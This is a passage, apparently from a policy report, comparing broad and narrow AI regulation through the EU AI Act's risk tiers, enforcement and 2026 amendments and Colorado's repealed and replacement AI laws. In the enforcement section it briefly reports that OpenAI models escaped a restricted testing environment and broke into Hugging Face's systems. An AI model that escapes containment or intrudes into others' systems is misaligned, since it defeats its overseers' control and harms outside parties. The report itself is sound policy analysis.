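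### What divided regulation costs firms

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, provide the first systematic evidence of what firms pay when several federal agencies oversee one subject. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the American government's daily journal, into 100 topics for the years 1994 to 2019. For each topic they calculated each agency's share of the words, *s*, and scored the topic's fragmentation as

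1 − Σ*s*²

A topic that only one agency writes about scores 0. If one agency writes 75 percent of the words and another writes 25 percent, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. Nuclear materials scored about that much, while freedom of information, which concerns nearly every agency, scored about 0.95. Kalmenovitz and colleagues then scored each company by weighting the topics according to how much of its annual report concerned them. Their data cover 60,573 company-years.

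The effects were modest but consistent. In a 2022 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues reported that when a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its overheads as a share of assets rose by 3.8 percent of a standard deviation. Productivity fell by 3.2 percent of a standard deviation and return on assets by about 5 percent. The company also had about six fewer listed competitors a year later, a large change when the median company had 26. The study compared each company with itself over time and controlled for the amount of regulation and for trends in each industry.

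Inconsistent rules seemed to cost companies more than duplicated ones. The effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller when agencies mostly covered a company's main topics in joint documents, and the researchers reasoned that agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* reports a related result for mergers, where the structure of regulation appeared to matter more than its volume.

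None of this shows that divided agencies enforce less. A company's costs could rise because it fills in two versions of the same form, or because two agencies watch it more closely than one would. The study also counts agencies rather than statutes, so a broad law with ten enforcers could score as highly fragmented.

Two of its findings even support divided authority. Companies with higher scores spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they didn't know which agency to lobby. Staff were promoted more when their agency was more active, especially when it moved into topics outside its main expertise, so officials may compete for a shared subject instead of leaving it to another agency.

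### Overlapping criminal offences

Narrow laws can also accumulate until several cover the same act. William Stuntz, a criminal law scholar, argued in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) that this accumulation shifts power from legislatures and courts to prosecutors. Legislators gain votes by creating offences but seldom by repealing them. Prosecutors then choose from a long list of charges and threaten the heavier ones to obtain guilty pleas.

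Suppose a defendant has a 50 percent chance of conviction for an offence that carries three years in prison. A defendant who cares only about the expected time in prison should refuse a plea deal for two years, because a trial means 1.5 years on average. If overlapping offences raise the possible sentence for the same act to eight years, a trial means four years on average, and the defendant should accept the deal even though the evidence hasn't changed.

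By this reasoning, splitting could increase convictions while making enforcement less accountable. Courts would hold fewer trials and so have fewer chances to decide what the new offences mean, leaving prosecutors to decide in practice whom the law punishes. The argument applies most directly to people who make sexual deepfakes, since they may also have broken older laws on harassment, extortion or child sexual abuse. It applies less to AI companies, whose duties are mostly civil. It also does not clearly favour broad laws, because Stuntz thought that offences covering too much conduct gave prosecutors the same kind of power.

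### Laws that don't mention AI

The broadest option is to rely on laws that name no technology. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, defended this approach at a 1996 conference on internet law. He said that courts had decided many cases about the sale of horses and about people kicked by horses, but that a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow. He argued that students would learn more from the general law of property, contracts and injuries.

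Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that there was something distinctive to learn from the internet. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website of the time could not, so the same ban on selling pornography to children worked differently online. Programmers could change this by changing the software. Lessig concluded that lawmakers had to consider how software design controls behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms.

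Easterbrook's argument counts against a broad AI statute as well as narrow ones, because both single out a technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes this position on AI and would leave most problems to the courts. Defamation liability, for example, depends on fault and publication, whether a person or a machine composed the words. The activist Robby Starbuck could therefore sue Meta in 2025, alleging that its model had generated a false statement that he joined the riot at the US Capitol. To warn against technology-specific law, Dickinson cites the detailed rules that legislatures once made for elevators, including a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed operators in cities of more than 50,000 people.

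General law has fewer gaps in what it covers, but someone must still prove a breach. Dickinson concedes that this can be difficult when, for example, a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can identify the design error. Courts could presume carelessness or impose liability without fault. Even then, most enforcement would depend on injured people who know that AI harmed them and can afford to sue.

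Paul Ohm, another law professor, defended technology-specific statutes in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). When a new technology falls outside such a statute, legislators have to reconsider how much power the police should have over it. A neutral law would extend existing police powers to the technology without that debate. Ohm sees some value in the gaps that supporters of broad laws want to close, but his argument is about limits on government surveillance, whereas a gap in a law against fake nudes leaves victims unprotected while legislators debate.

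Herbosch proposes combining general law with a few specific duties. Existing negligence and discrimination law would still determine what counts as wrongful, and new rules would require developers to keep records of how their systems perform and what they did to improve them. These records would address the problem of proof at fairly low cost. Herbosch prefers this approach to the EU AI Act's separate duties on accuracy, explanation and human oversight because a negligence court can weigh these together and may, for example, expect less explanation if a system is very accurate.

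### Present and future harms

Advocates of AI regulation disagree about whether to concentrate on harms that already occur, such as discrimination, or on possible catastrophes. Arbel and colleagues think they don't have to choose. A law against present harms gives legislators something to amend when a more dangerous system appears, and early lawsuits can expose faulty systems before they do widespread damage. Fear of catastrophe can also win support for regulation from people who wouldn't normally take an interest in privacy or bias.

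Such a coalition could offset the united opposition that broad laws may provoke. Arbel and colleagues compare this to climate change, where people who recognise the long-term dangers are also likely to recognise the immediate ones. But the analogy concerns public opinion, and a larger coalition may help pass a law, then break up before it can make sure the government pays for inspectors. Arbel and colleagues also accept that legislatures should pass some laws against particular harms, so they are arguing for a broad law alongside narrower ones.

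Herbosch connects present and future harms more narrowly, through records and risk reports, which help people suing over today's systems and also keep regulators informed as AI becomes more capable.

### Predictions

These arguments, together with those for splitting, lead to different expectations about actual laws:

- If gaps are the main problem, regulators with broad laws should bring the first cases over new harms, while legislatures that split are still drafting. The dates to compare are when a harm became widely known and when someone first faced a penalty for it.
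- If evasion is common, many firms should claim that a narrow law doesn't cover them, often after small changes to a product. Under a broad law they should dispute their risk category less often.
- If pooled expertise matters, a regulator with wide powers should trace complaints about several products to one model and order changes to the model itself.
- Where several agencies can act against the same conduct, there should be more cases if each has its own budget and evidence, and long delays if none has the lead.
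- If dilution is the stronger effect, a broad law should produce cases about breaches that are easy to prove, such as missing documents, and few about bias or psychological harm.
- If breadth matters little in itself, broad and narrow laws of similar age should have similar records once their budgets, penalties and rights to sue are also similar.

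## The EU AI Act: one law sorted by risk

The EU AI Act is a broad statute, but parts of it are as specific as a narrow law. It bans nine practices, regulates a closed list of high-risk uses, requires labels on AI-made content, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. These parts took effect at different times and have different enforcers, so researchers can compare specific and general duties within one law.

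### The risk categories

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, sets out four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk. Nobody may sell or use these systems, apart from a few exceptions. The bans cover social scoring, for example, and software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils.
- High risk. Companies may sell these systems if they meet detailed requirements on data, testing, documentation and human oversight.
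- Limited risk. Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-made content.
- Minimal risk. The Act imposes almost no duties.

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first group covers AI that is a safety component of a product that already needs outside inspection under EU law, such as a surgical robot. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

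Only particular uses within those areas are on the list. A program that answers new employees' questions about company policy, for instance, is used in employment but isn't listed. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider itself states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

### A program that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software firm (the provider) sells a program that scores CVs and gives employers (the deployers) a list of the five best applicants. Annex III includes AI for recruiting and selecting people, so the program is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

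The exemption is for listed uses that pose no significant risk, including those that don't materially influence a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording, under which the system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve work that a person has already finished;
- look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
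- do preparatory work for a later assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never qualify.

The ranking program almost certainly fails this test. The European Commission's *Employment*, a help page with worked examples, treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override its scores. Software that only organises CVs in a searchable database or only schedules interviews is exempt. The provider decides whether its own product is exempt. It must write down its reasons before selling the product, register the product in an EU database, and show the reasons to any authority that asks.

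A firm might redesign its program to avoid the high-risk category, as supporters of broad laws fear firms will do to avoid narrow ones. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would block two obvious attempts. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the category, because the program's purpose stays the same. Splitting the program into modules that each look harmless doesn't work either, because authorities should assess the modules together if their combined output influences a decision. The guidelines leave less room for escape than New York City's narrow definition does, but courts don't have to follow them.

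Before selling the program, the provider must identify and reduce the risks it could pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must examine the training data for bias and make sure they are "sufficiently representative" of the people the program will judge. It must test the program against metrics chosen in advance, write technical documentation, design the program so that people can oversee it, and run a quality-management system. After the sale, it must monitor the program's performance and report serious incidents.

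Before a hiring program goes on sale, its provider assesses whether it meets these requirements, signs a declaration that it does, and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The law doesn't require an independent assessor, because biometric systems are the only use on the Annex III list that can require one.

The employer has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, keep the program's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about the program. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority and ask the employer to explain the program's role in the decision, but the Act gives the applicant no right to damages.

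The responsible authority is usually the national market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. It can demand documents, test the program, order the provider to correct or withdraw it, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A large provider with revenue of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small one with revenue of €5 million up to €150,000.

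These high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, and some programs will be exempt for longer. If the provider sells the first copy before that date, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the program's design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption gives firms a reason to release products early and then avoid significant design changes, although software companies may find that hard to do for long.

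### An image generator

Suppose another company runs a website that turns written descriptions into pictures. Making pictures isn't on the high-risk list, so the company has no duty under the Act to test for bias or run a risk-management system. Its main duty is to put a machine-readable mark in each picture so that software can recognise it as AI-made. A business that uses the website to make a deepfake must disclose that the picture is artificial. A person who makes one for private purposes has no such duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

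These transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The industry's code of practice on marking is voluntary. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the duties bind companies whether or not they sign the code, and that signing gives them a documented way to show compliance.

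According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is also €15 million or 3 percent of revenue. A company that fails to mark an AI-generated picture therefore faces the same maximum fine as one that sells a biased hiring program. The risk categories determine what companies have to do, but they don't affect the maximum fine except for banned uses.

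The Act's transparency rules do little to help victims of nudification, and until December 2026 it had few other provisions that did. The Act now bans AI systems made for nudification and those without reasonable safeguards against it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of revenue.

### Who enforces the Act

Many authorities enforce the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid system in which national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A board of national representatives advises both.

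The 2026 amending regulation gave the AI Office more to do. The Office alone now supervises two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, or corporate group, that developed the model;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves.

National authorities remain responsible for the exceptions to the first group: AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that protects critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

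Two identical hiring programs could therefore have different supervisors. A national authority would supervise a firm that built its program on another company's model, but the AI Office would supervise the model's developer if it sold the same program. In both cases, a national authority would supervise the employers that bought the program.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the Office's new powers to 2 August 2026. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, and order it to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. They can accept a company's promises to change and make those promises binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily income or revenue for each day of delay. The Office can also recover the cost of an investigation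 from a company that broke the law, which could ease the budget problem that makes large mandates hard to enforce.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to say whether it will, and to give reasons if it won't. Because the Office's competence is exclusive, nobody else can bring the case under the AI Act, even if the Office declines it or misses the deadline. In American consumer finance, by contrast, the 120-day rule lets a banking regulator bring the case itself after the deadline.

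Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can't fine anyone under the Act. But they can obtain a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the company if necessary, and use it to enforce other laws, such as those on discrimination. This could help them get evidence of bias, which is usually on a company's own servers, but only if the country has a market surveillance authority.

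Supporters of broad laws hope that one regulator will see connections between cases. The Act achieves this only in part. If one company develops a model and sells a tutoring app and a hiring program based on it, the AI Office can examine all three. If independent firms make the products, the Office can examine the model, but one or more national authorities examine the products.

Online platforms also come under the Digital Services Act, which a different Commission team enforces. The 2026 amending regulation lets officials use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. ChatGPT is now subject to both laws because the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

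### What the 2026 amending regulation changed

The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring programs and other listed high-risk uses would have begun.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
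| Transparency duties | August 2026 | Unchanged, with four more months for existing generators to mark their output |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires. Standards turn the Act's vaguer duties into criteria a company can check. A firm that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Without one, it has to decide for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" data, for example. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February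 2026 for guidelines on the high-risk category, and was still consulting on a draft in May.

Other amendments narrowed the Act. Fewer product components now count as safety components, and a duty to ensure that staff understand AI became a duty to support their learning. Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery law by August 2028. For other products, it can lift individual duties where a product law already gives the same protection. For all these products, the EU has moved from lumping towards splitting, mainly to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules.

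### Investigations and fines so far

Many EU countries were slow to appoint enforcers. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. Some of the others may have chosen an authority but not yet been listed. In August 2026, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor, so Danes had nowhere to file complaints when the transparency duties began.

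*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half apply the AI Act. It concludes that differences in enforcement now threaten the EU's single market more than differences in national rules do. For example, a provider of hiring software might face inspections in one country and none in another, even though the law is the same in both.

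The AI Office has few staff to exercise its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk reports that the New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 in September. The amending regulation requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process. Legislators gave the Office more companies to supervise without guaranteeing it more staff, and critics of broad laws expect enforcement to weaken in this way.

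No fine under the Act had become public by the autumn of 2026. The most substantial sign of enforcement is a report by Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, that on 1 September the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright. Mills calls these requests the first enforcement actions under the new powers. The report comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. Even if it is right, a request for information is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission suspects a breach.

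In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times found it unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

The lack of fines is weak evidence about the transparency duties, which are only a few months old, and somewhat stronger evidence about the first eight bans, which have applied since February 2025 and have carried fines since August 2025. Companies may have obeyed the bans, or may seldom have used the banned practices in Europe, but in countries without a working authority, nobody could check.

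### Did breadth delay the high-risk duties?

The Act's timetable appears to support the dilution argument. The specific bans applied first. In 2026 legislators added another and brought it into force in less than five months. In the same regulation, they postponed the general duties for listed uses by sixteen months.

The original law deliberately started the bans eighteen months before most high-risk duties, since a company needs less time to stop scraping faces from the internet than to build a quality-management system. The late standards and missing authorities explain only the later postponement.

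The Act's breadth may have delayed the standards, though the legislators' account doesn't establish that it did. The same requirements on data, accuracy and oversight have to work for exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and a standard for hiring software alone might have been easier to write. But a separate hiring law with the same duties would also have needed a standard for representative data and an enforcer in each country. A hiring law with one exact rule, such as a yearly audit, could probably have taken effect sooner, but it would have required much less of companies.

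The new ban also shows an advantage of already having a broad law. Legislators could add a paragraph to the existing list of prohibitions and use the law's definitions, fines and authorities, as Arbel and colleagues expected when they argued that early laws give legislators something to amend. The fast rule and the slow ones belong to the same statute, so the number of harms it covers cannot explain the difference in speed. The most likely explanation is how much preparation each duty needs.

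Specific rules have not been enough to produce enforcement either. The first eight bans are mostly more specific than the high-risk duties and came into force on time, yet they have led to no known fines. The dilution argument's other main prediction is that enforcers will pursue missing documents and neglect bias, but nobody can test this on hiring programs until the high-risk duties apply to them in December 2027.

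### Critics of the categories, and the replies

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) summarises several academic criticisms of the Act. The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that its risk categories are predefined and inflexible, and that providers largely certify their own compliance without independent technical scrutiny. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation, blames industry lobbying for broad exemptions from the high-risk category.

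The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses without new legislation, so the categories are less rigid than Ebers's objection suggests. It can remove uses that have become safe and add uses that are at least as dangerous as those already listed, but only within the eight existing areas. A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm fits none of these areas, so classifying such chatbots as high-risk would require a new law, although the Act's ban on harmful manipulation might cover an extreme case.

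The Commission defends the closed list in its draft guidelines as "targeted and proportionate", because it spares most AI systems used in those eight areas from unnecessary burdens. It also interprets the exemptions fairly strictly, which partly answers Wachter's criticism. Self-certification is harder to defend at present. EU product law often relies on it and has authorities check products after they go on sale, but those checks can't happen in a country with no working authority.

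In a separate criticism, Wachter, Johann Laux and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act confuses acceptable risk with trustworthiness, which also depends on whether institutions are legitimate. Under the Act, a provider must reduce its system's remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The provider of a hiring program makes that judgement first, and the applicants who would suffer from its mistakes have no say. Evidence that the risk is small doesn't give them a reason to trust whoever decided that it was acceptable.

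Levy and Perl add that the Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Aviation rules, by contrast, allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. A provider under the AI Act must test against "appropriate" thresholds, which leaves much of the choice to the provider. For example, a hiring program that selects women at 70 percent of the rate for men would pass if its provider had set the minimum at 60 percent, but fail if the provider had set it at 80 percent.

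Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the highest acceptable failure rate for each kind of system. A statistical test would then estimate how often small random changes to the input alter the system's answer, without requiring access to its inner workings. This would make the law easier to enforce, since an inspector could repeat the test and compare the result with the published limit. The test suits a car's automatic brakes better than a hiring program, because a program that consistently ranked women below equally qualified men could still pass if small changes to the input rarely altered its rankings.

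The legal scholar Raposo makes nearly the opposite objection, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The core requirements for hiring programs are indeed much the same as before. But the later start date makes the exemption for products already on sale more important, and the changes for machinery are more than cosmetic.

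Other critics blame weak enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the Hugging Face incident that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk. Voss also complained that the EU had neglected liability for AI. Other members have proposed adding liability to the Act, and Kaminski also wants legislators to add it to risk regulation.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replies that such rules build the trust that innovation depends on, and has promised to keep enforcing them. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready by the time the delayed duties apply. If it doesn't, legislators will have to choose in 2027 between postponing the duties again and enforcing requirements that companies can't easily interpret.

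## Colorado's broad AI law and its narrower replacement

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, while Colorado repealed similar duties before they took effect. Legislators first delayed the state's 2024 AI Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged it in court with the federal government's support, and a narrower law replaced it in May 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, so neither law has led to a penalty. The two are still worth comparing because they differ mainly in what companies have to do. They have the same enforcer and maximum penalty, and neither lets injured people sue under it.

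### The 2024 law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed one harm, algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. These decisions concerned education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

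Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. A deployer also had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment of each high-risk system at least once a year. The assessment described the system's purpose and data, its risks of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about them. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments.

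A company that took the required steps was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. This made a vague standard work somewhat more like a rule, but the law didn't specify how far approval rates for different groups could diverge before a careful company had to act.

### From delay to repeal

The law had critics from the beginning. Governor Jared Polis signed it while warning that it could hamper the state's AI industry, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, had testified against the bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

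The duties were scheduled to start in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, but they could agree on little else, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). A state work group kept looking for a compromise, and in March 2026 it proposed replacing the duty of care with notices and individual rights similar to those in privacy law.

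Meanwhile, in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the executive order, he criticised Colorado's law in particular, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its complaint raised six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Some concerned free speech, since xAI regards developing a model as an "expressive act". xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders, and that the law denied people equal protection because it exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

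xAI also claimed that the law was too vague to be constitutional. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, from Mealey's, reports that xAI objected that the law didn't adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination". xAI added that vague terms invite arbitrary enforcement when a single official decides whom to sue. The objection has some force, because a company could break the law through unequal results it never intended. But the law did define the first two terms, and American courts routinely apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases. The attorney general could also have issued rules to clarify the terms.

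The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, apparently its first such move against a state AI law, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Sources give two explanations for why enforcement stopped, which may both be true. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes a temporary restraining order that a federal court issued on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites a promise by Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, not to enforce the law that summer.

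Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law in the Senate, also sponsored its replacement.

### What the replacement kept and dropped

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output for decisions about people.

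| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that are a substantial factor in decisions in eight areas | Those that "materially influence" decisions in seven areas |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; older discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Notice to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
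| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons, the system's role, and the data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; more detail on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for at least three years | Evidence of compliance, for at least three years |
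| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |
| Chance to fix a breach | A defence for companies that found and fixed their own breaches and followed a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |

Developers must still give deployers documentation about a system's uses, training data and limitations.

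The maximum penalty comes from Colorado's general consumer-protection law, which counts each affected consumer separately. A landlord that sent no explanations to 50 rejected applicants could therefore owe up to $1 million. But it might owe nothing, because the attorney general must notify a company of any breach he thinks it can fix, and he can't sue if the company fixes it within 60 days. A company that expected a notice would have little financial reason to comply before receiving one. The main safeguard against such delay is that the attorney general can sue without notice if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

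The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 800 working hours. If an investigation took 200 hours, the new money would pay for four that year, or fewer if some of it went to writing rules. The department can also use its existing consumer-protection staff.

From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has filed and how many companies he has allowed to fix their breaches. These figures would be unusually good evidence of enforcement. But the subsection that requires the reports, which also sets the 60-day period, expires on 1 January 2030. Unless legislators extend it, there will be only two reports.

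### A rejected rental applicant

Suppose a property company with 200 employees uses a program that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay. An employee sees a score of 42, glances at the file and rejects the applicant. The score is low partly because the program counted two lease violations, although a previous landlord had investigated both and cleared the applicant.

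The 2024 law would have required the company to assess the program for discrimination before the refusal. Afterward, the company would have had to tell the applicant the main reasons for the refusal, how the score contributed, and where the data came from. The applicant could have corrected errors in the data and, if human review was technically feasible, appealed to a person.

Under the replacement, the company must describe the decision and the program's role within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require reasons. The company would have to disclose the score of 42 and the data behind it, and couldn't just cite its "internal standards or policies".

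The applicant could then ask the company to correct the record of the two violations. The applicant couldn't demand a different score, but under the draft rules the company would have to make the decision again with the corrected data.

The applicant could also ask for a human review. The draft rules presume that a review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", and they apply this to a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew a lease. A company might reply that a rejected applicant can rent somewhere else. If the company owes a review, the reviewer must consider the applicant's evidence without help from automated decision-making software. The company has 45 days to finish and must put the refusal on hold "where possible", but another tenant may have moved in by the time the review ends.

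These rights help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but they do much less about bias. If the program approved 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of equally reliable Black applicants, no single letter would reveal the difference, because each explains only one decision. The 2024 law required the company to look for such patterns and report any discrimination it found, but the replacement doesn't require anyone to calculate the two rates.

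A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination law. The replacement law helps a little by confirming that both developers and deployers can be liable, and by voiding contracts that shift the cost of one party's discrimination to the other. But the applicant would first have to suspect bias and then get the evidence from the company.

### The dispute over "materially influence"

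All these duties depend on whether the software "materially influenced" the decision. The statute requires the output to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, and it lets the attorney general specify the details.

In August 2026 the attorney general proposed two versions, which the law firm blog Byte Back (2026) compares. Under Standard 1, a company would escape only if the output had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect. Under Standard 2, it would escape if the output wasn't a substantial factor, for example because an employee with the authority to decide had relied mainly on other information. The property company would probably fail both tests, because its employee only glanced at the file. It would have a better chance under Standard 2 if the employee had phoned previous landlords and given the score little weight.

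Both versions presume that a score mattered if it was about the applicant, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision was consistent with it. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that its employee judged the applicant independently.

An interim draft in October adopted Standard 2, which business groups preferred, but kept the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". If a careful employee and an accurate program independently agree on 90 out of 100 applicants, the presumption covers all 90. But without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what an employee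 was thinking. The company has the records, so it can more easily show how the employee decided.

The interim draft also lets companies rebut the presumption by showing that they applied a fixed cut-off consistently. The August draft had included an example in which a charity owed an explanation to people its software refused housing grants because they earned more than $75,000. If the final rules accept such a cut-off as a rebuttal, some people refused this way may lose the right to an explanation.

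The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, wants a narrower test and points to California, whose rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (CCIA, 2026). A company there can stay outside the rules if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision.

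### The 1 January start

xAI's lawsuit was still continuing in October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. It attacks a law that Colorado has since replaced, and the replacement contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so much of the complaint may no longer matter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could still delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, continued to give 1 January as the start date.

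Lawyers also disagree about whether the law will take effect on schedule if the attorney general's rules are late. Davis Polk (2026) describes the start as conditional on the rules being finished, while Byte Back predicts that the law will apply anyway. The statute supports Byte Back's reading, because it sets the date without that condition.

At a hearing on 26 October, technology and banking groups asked for more time. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define those words. Weiser reaches his term limit in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to keep the promise.

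### Lost accountability or a workable law

In October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules under the new law, EPIC reports. Such rules could improve explanations and reviews, but they couldn't easily restore the duty to prevent discrimination, which the legislature removed. That removal is the largest loss of accountability, because the attorney general can still penalise a company under Colorado's AI law for failing to send a required letter, but no longer for carelessly using a biased program.

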